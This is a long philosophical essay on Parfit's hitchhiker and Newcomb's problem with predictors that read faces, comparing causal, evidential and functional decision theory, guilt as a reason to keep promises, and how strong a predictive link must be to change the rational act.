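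But Soares also assumes that a candidate who knows he will be timid looks shy, and that one who knows he will be bold looks confident. A candidate who foresees that he will accept the argument for timidity therefore looks shy and gets nothing. Candidates who predict themselves correctly can only get $100,000 by being bold or $0 by being timid. Soares thinks the argument goes wrong by holding demeanour fixed when it compares boldness with timidity, because a candidate who chose differently would have looked different.

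The argument for timidity is weaker than the one for taking both boxes, which gains an extra thousand whatever the predictor did. If the candidate assigns probability c to having looked confident, acting timidly is better by only $10 × (1 − c). If he is certain that he looked confident, c is 1 and the two acts are equally good. A causal agent could therefore expect to be bold, look confident, know that he did, and be bold without any loss. But any doubt about how he looked makes timidity better again, and real candidates are rarely certain of the impression they have made.

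Soares says that a causal agent who saw the interview coming would commit himself to boldness, but would then have to use something other than causal reasoning in the interview itself. The candidate could instead keep reasoning causally if he gave a friend $20 beforehand and asked her to return it only if he acted boldly. If he came across as shy, timidity would then cost him $20 and boldness $10, so he would have a causal reason to be bold. Knowing this beforehand, he would look confident, get the job and collect his $20.

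The right choice depends on what causes the candidate's shyness. If he has always looked shy around strangers, expecting to be bold will not change his face, so he will lose $10 by acting boldly. By Soares's own standard, he should then be timid.

### Guilt as a reason to pay

The candidate's deposit changes what he stands to lose, and emotions can do the same without a friend to hold the money. In the 1980s, the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank, who later ran the prisoner's dilemma experiment with strangers, argued that emotions can guarantee promises and threats. A person prone to guilt has a reason to keep a promise after he has received the benefit. A person prone to rage may carry out a threat even when doing so hurts him, while a calmer man who expected to cut his hand would not.

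Suppose the hitchhiker would feel guilty about cheating his rescuer, and the guilt would be as bad for him as losing $5,000. Paying would cost him only $1,000, so he pays. He doesn't have to imagine that his face would have looked different if he had refused. He holds everything in the desert fixed, as causal decision theory requires, but he wants something that Yudkowsky's perfectly selfish traveller does not.

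The same guilt helps him in the desert. He can foresee how he would feel if he cheated, so he expects to pay and can promise honestly. If his face shows this, the driver takes him. His temperament and wants both favor paying, and he predicts that he will pay, so he never has to resolve to do something he will have no reason to do.

The essay *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* offers a different explanation of why a survivor might pay his rescuer. He might care about the rescuer's gain, or he might care only about himself but make decisions in a way that gets people rescued from deserts. He would behave identically in either case, and the essay favours the second explanation because it assumes less about what he values. It suggests that natural selection, like the driver in the desert, favoured minds that would act this way without any future benefit, and that people experience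 the result as a moral feeling.

The first reader to comment preferred not to change decision theory. In that reader's account, people evolved a dislike of breaking promises and body language that makes them bad at lying. The hitchhiker promises to pay, the driver judges from his manner that he probably means it, and the hitchhiker pays because breaking his word would be worse than paying. Soares grants that a sense of honour or fairness changes the payoffs for real people and often helps them do well in these situations.

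These explanations agree about the ordinary case but predict different behaviour at a higher price. If the driver asks for $20,000, a traveller whose guilt at not paying would feel as bad as losing $5,000 will refuse to pay once he is in town. He can foresee this in the desert, his face may show it, and the driver may leave him there to die, though he would gladly have given $20,000 for his life. A traveller who decides in whatever way gets people rescued would still pay.

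Guilt also requires someone to have been wronged. In the essay's version of the story, the rescuer is a perfect predictor who asks for one cent and never speaks to the traveller, so the traveller has no promise to break. In Newcomb's problem, few people would feel guilty about taking a thousand dollars that the predictor left out for them. And some people feel very little guilt, or feel less in town than they expected. Frank and Hirshleifer's proposal may explain why most people would pay the driver, but it leaves open what a perfectly selfish traveller ought to do.

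### Rewarding the disposition or the act

A perfectly selfish traveller who follows causal decision theory may well die in the desert, while a traveller who would pay gets home. Critics raise the same complaint in Newcomb's problem when they ask causal agents why they aren't rich if they are so rational. Gibbard and Harper answered that when a good predictor pays people to be irrational, irrational people will do well. On this view, the driver rewards a disposition to pay, but paying isn't rational just because the disposition is useful.

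The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Parfit's example of a useful disposition to act irrationally. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man realises that the robber will probably kill them all even if he obeys, so he takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. He reels around, urging the robber to kill the children he loves. Since threats can no longer influence him, the robber's best option is to leave before the police arrive. It was rational for the man to take the drug, but it would be odd to conclude that his raving was therefore rational.

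Critics can reply, as Yudkowsky does about Newcomb's predictor, that the driver is not biased against a way of thinking, since he wants to rescue anyone who is going to pay, whatever their reason. A causal decision theorist can agree but point out that the driver has already formed his opinion by the time the traveller reaches the cash machine, so paying gains the traveller nothing.

Sjölander thinks such arguments make no progress because people say one theory does better than another without defining "better". He adds the agent's decision theory to the diagram as a variable separate from the act. In his diagram of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the theory to the prediction, because the theory an agent follows may affect her eye movements, body language and brain activity. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction.

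We can intervene on the agent's act or on the theory she follows. If we set the act, the prediction stays the same, and taking both boxes is better by the small sum in the second box. If we set the theory, the prediction may change too. Sjölander imagines a policymaker who could get a population to follow one theory, perhaps through education, and who wants people to end up with as much as possible. Let x be the small sum, z the large sum, and Δ the increase in the probability that the predictor expects an agent to take both boxes when the policymaker switches her from evidential to causal decision theory. If Δ is less than x/z, the population does better under causal decision theory. If Δ is greater, it does better under evidential decision theory, provided that the predictor is accurate enough for evidential agents to take one box.

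With the usual sums, x/z is 0.001, so the policymaker should teach evidential decision theory if the switch changes the prediction for more than one agent in a thousand. Yet each agent she taught could have had another thousand dollars by taking both boxes. Both results come from the same diagram. A causal decision theorist can agree with the policymaker about what to teach and still deny that this settles what a person should do once the boxes are in front of her.

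The policymaker could not help the hitchhiker by switching him between these two theories, since he refuses to pay under both. She would have to teach him something else, such as always keeping his word.

Sjölander's comparison also assumes that if two theories lead everyone to the same act, the predictor is equally likely to expect that act under either. He acknowledges that followers of one theory might be harder to read than followers of another, but he sets the possibility aside. The assumption may not hold for faces, because a traveller's expression can depend on how he reasons as well as on what he decides. Suppose that all travellers would pay, but some were taught to keep promises without thinking and others to work out each time why keeping a promise is best. The second group might hesitate, and a driver could leave more of them in the desert.

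## Varying the decision procedure in functional decision theory

A traveller who follows functional decision theory pays at the cash machine if the driver's earlier response depended on what the traveller's decision procedure would conclude there. When Yudkowsky and Soares developed the theory, they had in mind predictors that model an agent's reasoning. A driver who only looks at a face has no such model, so a functional decision theorist has to explain what in the desert could have depended on a conclusion the traveller reaches later, in town.

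### Calculators, twins and the formula

Yudkowsky and Soares compare two distant calculators that both work out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, though a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit. Both displays subjunctively depend on the sum. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with colour. The calculators may both happen to be pink, but if the owner of one had bought a green calculator instead, the other would still be pink.

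Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down whatever her calculator displays would have written something else if the answer had been different.

Yudkowsky and Soares write the rules for CDT and FDT in nearly the same form:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for her diagram of what depends on what, x for what she has observed and V for the value of the outcome. The operation do(...) sets one variable and recalculates only what depends on it. E is the resulting expected value, and argmaxₐ gives the act a that makes that value highest.

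Under CDT, the agent sets her physical act, while under FDT she sets the output of her decision procedure. Her FDT diagram has to include everything that depends on that output, such as the same calculation in somebody else's head. FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides of its formula because, on the right, it is a variable in the agent's diagram. The variable stands for the answer her procedure gives to the problem she is facing. She can use it before she knows its value, just as someone can write "6288 + 1048" before adding the numbers.

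A prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins shows the difference. The twins sit in separate rooms and know that they reason in the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. A twin who defects while the other cooperates gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. A causal agent defects, because she can't influence her twin and gains $1,000 by defecting whatever the twin does. An FDT agent cooperates, because she thinks her twin will reach whatever conclusion she reaches. *Cheating Death in Damascus* states the general rule that all instances of an FDT agent's decision function vary together in the alternatives she imagines.

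Newcomb's predictor has an accurate mental representation of how the agent decides, so Yudkowsky and Soares say the agent in effect has a "twin" inside the predictor's mind. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an FDT agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both. A causal agent objects that taking both yields an extra $1,000 if the prediction is held fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that holding the prediction fixed while changing the decision is like imagining a working calculator that displays 3159 while the sum is still 7336.

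The same reasoning applies to the hitchhiker. A causal agent treats his chance of rescue as depending on his choice only if he chooses in the desert, by binding himself to pay. An FDT agent treats it as depending on his choice even when he chooses at the cash machine.

### The self-forecast as a second copy

A driver who reads faces does not run a copy of the traveller's decision procedure, but the traveller may run it twice. If he forecasts his choice in advance by working through it, he runs the procedure once in the desert to predict whether he will pay and again later to decide. Its output then determines both what he expects in the desert and whether he pays.

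In the calculator analogy, the forecast corresponds to the calculator in Paris and the decision to the one in Tokyo. The traveller's face corresponds to the Paris calculator's display, and the driver to the scribe, who copies down the answer without doing any arithmetic.

A sign can be reliable without depending on a second copy. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek supposes that Newcomb's predictor has "some reliable indicator" of how the agent's algorithm behaves. A face could be such an indicator, but it might indicate only temperament. The self-forecast explains why a face might have looked different if the decision had been different.

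Yudkowsky and Soares's discussion of the smoking lesion shows how an FDT agent handles temperament. They suppose that the lesion makes the agent like smoking, and that people who like smoking run a different decision procedure from people who don't. She can't tell which procedure is hers. When she imagines her procedure giving a different answer, she still imagines the same chance of having the lesion, because the lesion came before her decision and didn't compute anything. Similarly, a placid traveller's temperament may have shaped how he decides, but deciding differently would not have changed it, so he imagines the same placid face whether he pays or refuses.

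The copy can also be very small. Suppose a predictor can tell whether a woman will take one box but knows nothing else about her. An FDT agent in her position still takes one box, because the predictor needs to match only the part of her that makes this choice. The traveller's forecast can be just as limited, since he can foresee that he will pay without foreseeing the queue at the cash machine.

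Such a small copy works best for someone who decides by a simple rule. If the traveller's choice will depend on his mood, the driver's conversation and whatever he has recently read, a moment's thought in the desert is less likely to reproduce it, because much more of his mind is involved in the decision.

### When the forecast and the decision differ

Topper (2020) points out in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that a deterministic decision process gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. But the traveller's two computations have different inputs. In the desert he is thirsty and only imagines the cash machine, while in town he is safe and standing in front of it. The computations will agree only if these differences don't affect his answer.

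Suppose the traveller was too thirsty to think ahead and never predicted whether he would pay. His face would then have looked the same whichever answer his decision procedure was going to give at the cash machine, so under FDT he keeps the money, as he would under CDT. A careful driver can prevent this by asking the traveller whether he has really thought about what he will do in town, and watching his face as he answers. The question makes the traveller run the computation while the driver can still see the result.

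He might answer by remembering that he has always paid his debts. But he is remembering what his procedure did with other problems, and the formula has a separate variable for each problem. How far the answers should vary together depends on how he makes such decisions. If he follows a rule of repaying everyone, a refusal now would mean he had never followed that rule, and his past might have looked different too. If he considers each debt on its merits, he can imagine refusing this one without changing his record or the confidence it gave him.

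A sincerely mistaken traveller made a forecast that was wrong. Perhaps he likes to think well of himself, and would have believed he was going to pay whether or not he was. His face then depended on his self-regard, so under FDT he too may keep the money. But this holds only if he is right about where his belief came from. Anyone who would rather not pay has a motive to think he was only fooling himself in the desert. If the traveller tends to think this whenever he owes money, a good forecast would have reflected that tendency, and he would have looked uneasy.

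It is harder to say what the traveller should do if he hears a new argument in town. Suppose he forecast in the desert that he would pay, but a stranger in the queue for the cash machine then explains that paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened. He hadn't considered this argument when he made his forecast, so his procedure may not have computed in the desert what to do in the problem he now faces. On a strict reading of the formula, he can accept the argument and leave without paying.

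Some forecasts cover more than this. While he talked to the driver, the traveller might have asked himself whether anyone could talk him out of paying, and looked calm because he was sure nobody could. If he then gives in to the stranger, his forecast was wrong. When he imagines giving in, he should imagine that he had been easier to persuade all along, and that a more accurate forecast would have made him look doubtful. The driver could also have asked him whether he expected to change his mind in town.

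If the stranger tells the traveller that the driver is nearly blind and gives everyone a lift, the traveller learns that his face made no difference, and under FDT he has no reason to pay. By contrast, he learns nothing new about the driver from an argument that he could have thought of in the desert.

### After the agent has felt her own reaction

An agent who has felt her face knows something about the outcome before she chooses. Under CDT, she treats what she observed as fixed and compares her acts given that observation. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT, the observation instead determines which output she varies. If her face feels cool, she asks what would have happened if her procedure had given a different answer to the problem "my face feels cool, so what now?" Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which she chooses a whole policy, meaning a response to every observation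 she might make, though they say the difference doesn't matter for the problems in their paper.

Suppose an affect reader fills the closed box if and only if the agent's face stays cool. Her face stays cool 95% of the time when she expects to take one box and 5% of the time when she expects to take both. She can feel whether her face has stayed cool, so she knows what is in the box as surely as if it were transparent.

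A version of FDT could have the agent update on the feeling first and then treat it as fixed. Once she knows how her face felt, changing her procedure's output does not change what is in the box, so she takes both boxes. The tickle defence led an evidential agent to the same answer. But she can foresee this choice while the reader is watching her face, and her face usually burns because she expects to take both.

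An agent who chooses a policy in advance compares plans:

| Plan | What she expects to do | Average winnings |
|---|---|---:|
| One box, however her face feels | Take one | $950,000 |
| One box if cool, both if hot | Take one | $950,050 |
| One box if cool, both if hot | Take both | $50,950 |
| Both boxes, however her face feels | Take both | $51,000 |

Taking one box only if her face feels cool earns her only $50 more on average than always taking one, and only if she starts out expecting to take one. If she starts out expecting to take both, her face will probably burn and she will probably take both. Always taking one box avoids this risk. She might also like to take both boxes when her face is cool and one when it is hot. But she could not sensibly expect to take one box under that plan, because expecting to would usually cool her face and lead her to take both.

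Both good plans require her to leave a thousand dollars behind when her face is cool and she knows the million is there. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) holds that someone who is certain of her situation and what each act will bring should always take the better outcome. One reader pointed out in reply that a traveller who pays when he is safely in town also breaks this principle.

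MacAskill's most extreme example has a predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She has left a note saying that she predicted the agent would take the right-hand box, which costs $100, and so put a bomb in the left-hand box, which is free. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes the left-hand box anyway and burns to death. Abram Demski, who defends FDT, replies that we should judge the choice by the odds that defined the problem. He compares the burning agent to a gambler who has lost an extremely favourable bet.

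She would never get odds like these from an affect reader. If the predictor were wrong 1% of the time, and death were as bad as losing $1,000,000, a policy of taking the left-hand box would save $100 at an expected cost of $10,000. Even an agent who chose her policy in advance would therefore pay for the right-hand box.

According to the essay *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, many functional decision theorists argue that the person choosing may be the predictor's simulation, as Neal argues for causal agents. An affect reader does not simulate anyone, so a traveller who pays one has to justify paying by the merits of the policy.

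The traveller can still learn from what he felt. Suppose he gave the driver a false name and noticed that his face stayed calm. This suggests that his lies don't show on his face, so the driver's response probably didn't depend on whether the traveller was going to pay. Under FDT, he can use this information in town without treating everything he felt in the desert as fixed. A policy chosen in advance could include the same exception for people who discover that their faces don't show what they expect to do.

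### Between a regularity and a model

MacAskill also argues that most ways of predicting a choice don't involve anything like running the agent's algorithm. The predictor might know only where the agent comes from, and that Scots tend to take one box while the English tend to take both. Or she might have painted the transparent box green because green is the agent's favourite colour. In these cases, FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

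Several readers thought it was fine to take both boxes from a predictor who looks only at nationality. An Englishman who takes only the closed box still finds it empty, because the predictor based her prediction on his being English. Demski agrees that it isn't clear we should want to take one box from such a weak predictor, but he suggests that the choice may still be weakly linked to the prediction. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it influenced how they make this kind of choice. If one of them imagines deciding differently, he should perhaps imagine the rest of that 10% deciding differently too. The predictor's statistics about Scots would then shift, though perhaps not by enough to change her prediction.

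Demski's example suggests another way the driver's response could depend on the traveller's decision. The driver trusts placid faces because placid travellers have paid him before. If many of them reasoned just as this traveller does, and that reasoning led them to refuse to pay, the driver would have learned not to trust placid faces. The traveller's temperament would be the same, but the driver would respond to it differently. This matters only if a good share of the driver's earlier passengers decided as the traveller does, and few people follow any decision theory that closely.

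MacAskill's next objection concerns the boundary between regularities and predictions. In one case, a physical process, such as a lesion, makes people take one box and also causes money to appear in the closed box. An FDT agent takes both boxes. In a second case, a person instead inspects the process, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that a functional decision theorist would now recommend taking one box, and asks why adding this person should make such a difference. The person could be so simple-minded that he barely understands what he is doing.

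When the process is an emotional reaction, it need not matter whether a person reads it. We could tape a thermometer to the traveller's cheek and wire it to the car door, so that the door unlocks if his skin stays cool. If his skin is cool because he has correctly predicted that he will pay, then whether the door unlocks depends on his decision, even though a thermometer understands nothing. If his skin is cool because he is placid, the door doesn't depend on his decision, and replacing the thermometer with an expert on facial expressions like Paul Ekman wouldn't change that. The dependence comes from the traveller computing his decision in advance.

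The same boundary problem arises within the traveller's mind. One man pictures the cash machine, weighs the money against his promise and notices what he decides. Another pictures it briefly and feels that he would pay. A third has only a warm sense of being a decent person, and a fourth is just placid. We could add any number of intermediate cases, and it would be hard to say where a forecast ends and a temperament begins. MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny change in such a series could alter what someone ought to do.

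A functional decision theorist can reply that dependence comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it. Suppose a traveller thinks there is a 40% chance that his expression tracked his later decision. He can work out how badly off refusing would have left him if it did and if it didn't, and weight the two results by 40% and 60%. If he raises the 40% to 41%, the totals barely change. As the probability rises, the better act will at some point switch from refusing to paying, but this happens whenever people compare quantities. One of MacAskill's readers gives the example of a guest who will at some point switch hotels if the price of the first rises by a penny at a time.

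This explains why a small change can alter the choice, but not what makes 40% the right figure. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has shown how to work out subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment, which they call "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT. Demski answers that causal decision theorists also take their causal diagrams as given. But researchers have well-developed methods for discovering causes, and no comparable methods for discovering which computations depend on the same answer.

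The problem is a little easier for an affect reader than for a predictor in general, because only one link in the chain, the one between forecast and decision, is not causal. An experimenter could study that link by using a bonus to change what people decide and seeing whether their forecasts change too. If the forecasts did change, that would be good evidence that people work out their decisions in advance, though some might instead have learned that bonuses make them more generous.

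MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It does the same sums as ours in another notation if the minus sign means the opposite in that country, and different sums if the sign means what it does here. One reader replied that the notation doesn't matter for choosing. If an agent's simulation speaks French, her choice of two boxes corresponds to its "deux boîtes", and she can compare the consequences without settling whether the algorithms are identical. This is less of a problem for a self-forecast, because the traveller uses the same words and ideas for what he expects to do as for what he does.

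It is also unclear what it would mean for the procedure to give a different answer. A fixed function always gives the same output for the same input, so supposing otherwise is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 equals 3159. MacAskill says that if he tries to imagine a world where that sum comes out differently, he imagines one with radically different laws of nature. Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, thinks that most people can avoid the problem because they don't know which algorithm they use. They can ask what would happen if their algorithm, whichever it is, recommended something else. This is possible because a person could have had a different algorithm.

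Kocurek's suggestion suits a traveller who knows little about how he reasons, but makes it harder to work out what his face would have shown. If he had used a different algorithm, he might also have been a colder man. If he imagines changing everything that usually goes with refusing, he treats his temperament as though it depended on his decision, and considers much the same alternatives as an evidential agent. To avoid this, he has to imagine the smallest change to his reasoning that would have led him to refuse, and keep his temperament and manner fixed.

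### Links that an agent can use

A defender of FDT can also set aside the question of when two algorithms are the same and consider only the links that an agent can find, check and use. In this pragmatic version, the agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for anything that probably decides the way she does, such as a simulation of her or a person who reasons as she does. For each match, she works out the best she could do if her choice determined both decisions, and weights the result by the probability that the match is real. If this beats the CDT recommendation, she acts on it, and otherwise she follows CDT.

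The requirement that the hitchhiker can use the link is important. He can see that people who look trustworthy get lifts, but he can't produce the look at will. He may still be able to make himself willing to pay, for instance by thinking about how grateful he will be to the driver. His face would then change by itself, and he would get out of the desert.

The traveller also needs evidence that his face shows his forecasts. If his friends have always caught him when he planned to let them down, he has good reason to think it does, whereas a man who has bluffed successfully all his life has good reason to think the opposite. The two men can therefore follow the same theory, meet the same driver and act differently in town. A driver with an extraordinary record would justify more confidence, but the traveller should still ask whether the record comes from reading forecasts or from recognising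 placid people. Ideally he would see the results of a randomised trial, though he is unlikely to have them.

A traveller may also fail to find a link that exists between his decision and his face. Suppose his left eyelid flickers whenever he expects to break a promise, but neither he nor anyone he knows has ever noticed. He finds no link, so he reasons causally and expects to keep his money. His eyelid flickers and the driver leaves without him. He would have survived if he had been willing to act on weaker evidence, but he would then also have paid drivers who never looked at his face.

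## How strong the link must be to change the act

The stakes determine how strong the link between face and decision must be before a traveller should act on it, and this threshold can be calculated.

### Two thresholds

Let p be the agent's chance of a favourable reading if she would make the sacrifice, and q her chance if she would not. In Newcomb's problem, the sacrifice is the small prize, S, and a favourable reading puts the large prize, L, in the closed box. Taking one box is worth p × L on average, and taking both is worth q × L + S. She should therefore take one box when

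(p − q) × L > S.

With prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, the gap between p and q must exceed 0.001. If the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, its accuracy must exceed 50.05%, the figure Neal gives for evidential decision theory. If the large prize is ten times the small one, the gap must exceed 0.1 and the accuracy must exceed 55%.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) checked the 55% figure by simulation in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their program chose how often to take one box, and a simulated predictor had direct access to that frequency when it made its forecast. With prizes of $10 and $1, taking one box paid more when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, taking both paid more when it was below, and every frequency paid the same at exactly 55%. The program had the prizes and the accuracy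 from the start, so it did not have to estimate the strength of the link, which is the hard part for a traveller.

Accuracy can be misleading when the predictor makes one kind of error more often than the other. *Studying Topology of Time Lines Graph leads to an alternative approach* (2019) gives a general rule with separate accuracies for the two choices. With the usual prizes, the rule requires the two accuracies to add up to more than 1.001. Suppose 95% of people take one box, and a predictor fills the closed box for everybody. She is right 95% of the time, but p and q are both 1, so nobody has a reason to leave the thousand behind. Another predictor fills the box for 95% of one-boxers and 94% of two-boxers. In an evenly divided group she is right only 50.5% of the time, but the gap between p and q is 0.01, ten times what is needed.

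The hitchhiker's sum is slightly different because he pays only if the driver rescues him. If rescue is worth V and the price is c, he should pay when

p × (V − c) > q × V,

which is the same as q/p < 1 − c/V. What matters is therefore the ratio of the two chances. If death is equivalent to losing $1,000,000 and the price is $1,000, he should pay if refusing would leave him with less than 99.9% of the chance of rescue that a payer has. A driver who is equally accurate about payers and refusers needs an accuracy of only about 50.025%. If the driver rarely stops for anyone, and p is just 0.1, a gap slightly above 0.0001 is enough.

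The link must be much stronger for Parfit's stranded driver to have reason to pay. Suppose he would give up to $500 to avoid a night in the desert and has promised a stranger $400 for a lift. He should pay only if a refuser's chance of a lift is less than a fifth of a payer's. If the stranger picks up 90% of payers, she must pick up fewer than 18% of refusers.

The three theories disagree about which probabilities to put into these formulas. An evidential agent uses the raw gap, or what remains of it after she accounts for what she knows about herself. A functional agent uses the decision gap. For a causal agent who chooses after the reading, p and q are equal, so she never reaches the threshold.

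### Whether there is a minimum influence

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky claims that there is "no minimum influence, no threshold value" for taking such links into account. He argues that causal decision theory miscalculates expected values if the way other people treat us depends on our dispositions by even 0.0001. He thinks a threshold would make sense only if considering these links made an agent do worse in other problems. He believes it doesn't, because an agent who considers them acts just as a causal agent would when no such links exist.

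This is right about the calculation, but the act may stay the same. In Newcomb's problem, a gap of 0.0001 is worth $100. A causal agent thinks that taking both boxes is better by $1,000. On Yudkowsky's view the correct figure is $900, but she takes both boxes either way. She would not want to bind herself to one box in advance, because that would gain her $100 on average and cost her $1,000.

Yudkowsky accepts that the two calculations can lead to the same act, but says a slight influence will produce a slightly different act when the choice is continuous, such as how much money to spend. Suppose the hitchhiker can settle on any payment up to $1,000, the driver rescues about half of all travellers, and being willing to pay the full sum raises the chance of rescue by 0.0001. That increase is worth $100 to him, but the full payment would cost him about $500 on average. If the increase grows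 with the square root of the payment, being willing to pay $10 gets him a tenth of that increase, worth $10, at an average cost of $5. This is the best he can do, so the slight influence changes what he pays. But if the increase is proportional to the payment, each dollar he is willing to pay gains him 10 cents and costs him 50 cents on average, so he pays nothing, as a causal agent would.

The same faint influence could be enough to change the traveller's act if the payment were smaller. In Yudkowsky's original version, he owes $100. If death is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, a gap of 0.0001 in his chance of rescue is worth $100 to him. He pays only if he is rescued, so unless rescue is certain, the payment costs him less than $100 on average, and he should pay.

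Links this weak are hard to detect. If about half of all readings are favourable, a researcher would have to observe roughly two million people making each choice before a gap of 0.001 was two standard errors above zero. But the agent doesn't need to be sure the gap exists. If she thinks there is a 2% chance that it is 0.10 and a 98% chance that it is zero, her expected gap is 0.002, which is twice what she needs with the usual prizes. Bond and DePaulo found a gap of eight percentage points between how often people believe truths and how often they believe lies. A gap of that size would be enough for a functional agent if slightly more than an eightieth of it depended on the decision.

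### Warm and cold players

Consider an invented case with larger gaps. A face reader puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if a player's face looks open, and leaves it empty otherwise. Half the players are warm and half are cold. Of the warm players, 90% take one box, compared with 10% of the cold ones. Their faces depend on both temperament and choice:

| Temperament and choice | Share of all players | Chance of an open face |
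|---|---:|---:|
| Warm, one box | 45% | 0.9 |
| Warm, both boxes | 5% | 0.8 |
| Cold, one box | 5% | 0.3 |
| Cold, both boxes | 45% | 0.2 |

Nine in ten one-boxers are warm, so their chance of an open face is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. One in ten two-boxers is warm, so their chance is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. The gap between the two groups is 0.58, but among players of the same temperament it is 0.10. The other 0.48 arises because one-boxers are more often warm.

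Assume for now that the 0.10 is entirely due to the decision. Players who are going to take one box foresee this, and the forecast makes their faces slightly more open. Assume also that a player's temperament is not an output of her decision procedure, so it would have been the same if the procedure had reached a different conclusion. The theories then give the following verdicts to a player who chooses after the reader has looked:

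| Theory and what the player knows | Gap she uses | $1,000 in the visible box | $200,000 in the visible box |
|---|---:|---|---|
| EDT, ignorant of her temperament | 0.58 | One box | One box |
| EDT, knows her temperament | 0.10 | One box | Both boxes |
| EDT, has felt her own expression | 0 | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| CDT | 0 | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| FDT | 0.10 | One box | Both boxes |

The required gap is 0.001 when the visible box holds $1,000 and 0.2 when it holds $200,000. The FDT row applies to a player who has not felt her own expression. If she has felt it, the verdict also depends on whether she treats the feeling as fixed or follows a policy she chose before she had it.

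An evidential player who doesn't know her temperament would give up any amount below $580,000 to take one box, while a functional player would give up any amount below $100,000. With $200,000 in the visible box, the evidential player expects $840,000 from taking one box and $460,000 from taking both. If she learned she was warm, she would expect $900,000 from one box and $1,000,000 from both, and if she learned she was cold, she would expect $300,000 and $400,000. She therefore takes one box when she doesn't know her temperament, but would take both if she learned it, whichever it was.

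Pollock thinks this kind of pattern counts against taking one box. In Neal's retelling of his argument, a predictor relies on a gene, and a player can take a test to find out which variant she has. Pollock argues that she should take both boxes whatever the result, so she should also take both without the test. The philosopher Arif Ahmed replies that she faces different problems before and after the test, because her choice is a symptom of the gene's effects only while she doesn't know her variant. He says that dismissing this difference assumes that evidential decision theory is wrong.

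The evidential player's $840,000 also depends on her being a typical player. Suppose she knows that everyone who reasons as she does takes one box, whatever their temperament. Her choice is then no evidence of whether she is warm, and she too should use the gap of 0.10. If half of such players are warm, they average $600,000 by taking one box and would average $700,000 by taking both. Neal's definition of Newcomb's problem requires the player to be typical, meaning that nothing she knows about herself, including how her deliberation is going, may change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy in her own case.

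If the same faces belonged to hitchhikers, and the driver rescued everyone who looked open, a warm traveller and a cold one should pay different amounts under FDT. A warm traveller who values his life at $1,000,000 should pay up to about $111,000, because refusing would reduce his chance of rescue from 0.9 to 0.8. A cold traveller who values his life equally should pay up to about $333,000, because refusing would reduce his chance from 0.3 to 0.2. The cold traveller's limit is higher because he is less likely to have to pay, while refusing lowers both travellers' chances by the same 0.1.

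### If the assumptions fail

The gap within each temperament may not be entirely due to the decision. Perhaps some warm players are steadier than others, and steadiness makes people both look open and take one box. If steadiness explained the whole 0.10, the decision gap would be zero, and a functional player would take both boxes with either amount in the visible box. An evidential player who knew her temperament but not her steadiness would still take one box when the visible box held $1,000. If a tenth of the 0.10 depended on the decision, the decision gap would be 0.01, and the functional player would also take one box when the visible box held $1,000.

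The decision gap could also be larger than 0.10 if players who think hard are more likely to take one box but frown while they think. Their frowns would hide part of the difference that the decision makes. To find it, an observer would have to compare players who have the same temperament and have thought equally hard.

The assumption about temperament matters more when the visible box holds $200,000. A woman might be warm because she has spent years following a rule of treating people generously, and the same rule might now lead her to take one box. To imagine her procedure choosing both boxes, she may have to imagine that she had always followed a different rule and become a colder person. If temperament varied with the decision as closely as it does across all players, the functional player would use the full gap of 0.58 and take one box even with $200,000 in the visible one.

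She might think that temperament depends on the procedure in this way for only some people. If she gives probability t to being one of them, her gap is 0.10 + 0.48 × t, which exceeds 0.2 once t is above about 21%. Having chosen generously on earlier occasions is enough only if those choices came from the same rule that settles this one. A causal player still takes both boxes whichever assumption fails.

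### What the predictor knows that the agent doesn't

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, relates the size of the gap to how much more the predictor knows than the agent, Alice. He divides Alice into one system that estimates what is true and another that makes her choices. The first isn't certain what the second will do. The predictor has the same prior probabilities as Alice and all her information, possibly more. It calculates the probability that she will take one box and fills the closed box with that probability.

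Let b be Alice's own estimate of the chance that she will take one box. She doesn't know the predictor's forecast, but she expects it to equal b on average. Let σ² be its variance, which measures how far she expects the predictor's extra information to move its forecast away from b. Hoang proves that

P(full | one box) = b + σ²/b, and P(full | both) = b − σ²/(1 − b).

Taking one box makes high forecasts more likely than taking both does. The average forecast is σ²/(b(1 − b)) higher when Alice takes one box, so she should take one box if this difference is at least S/L.

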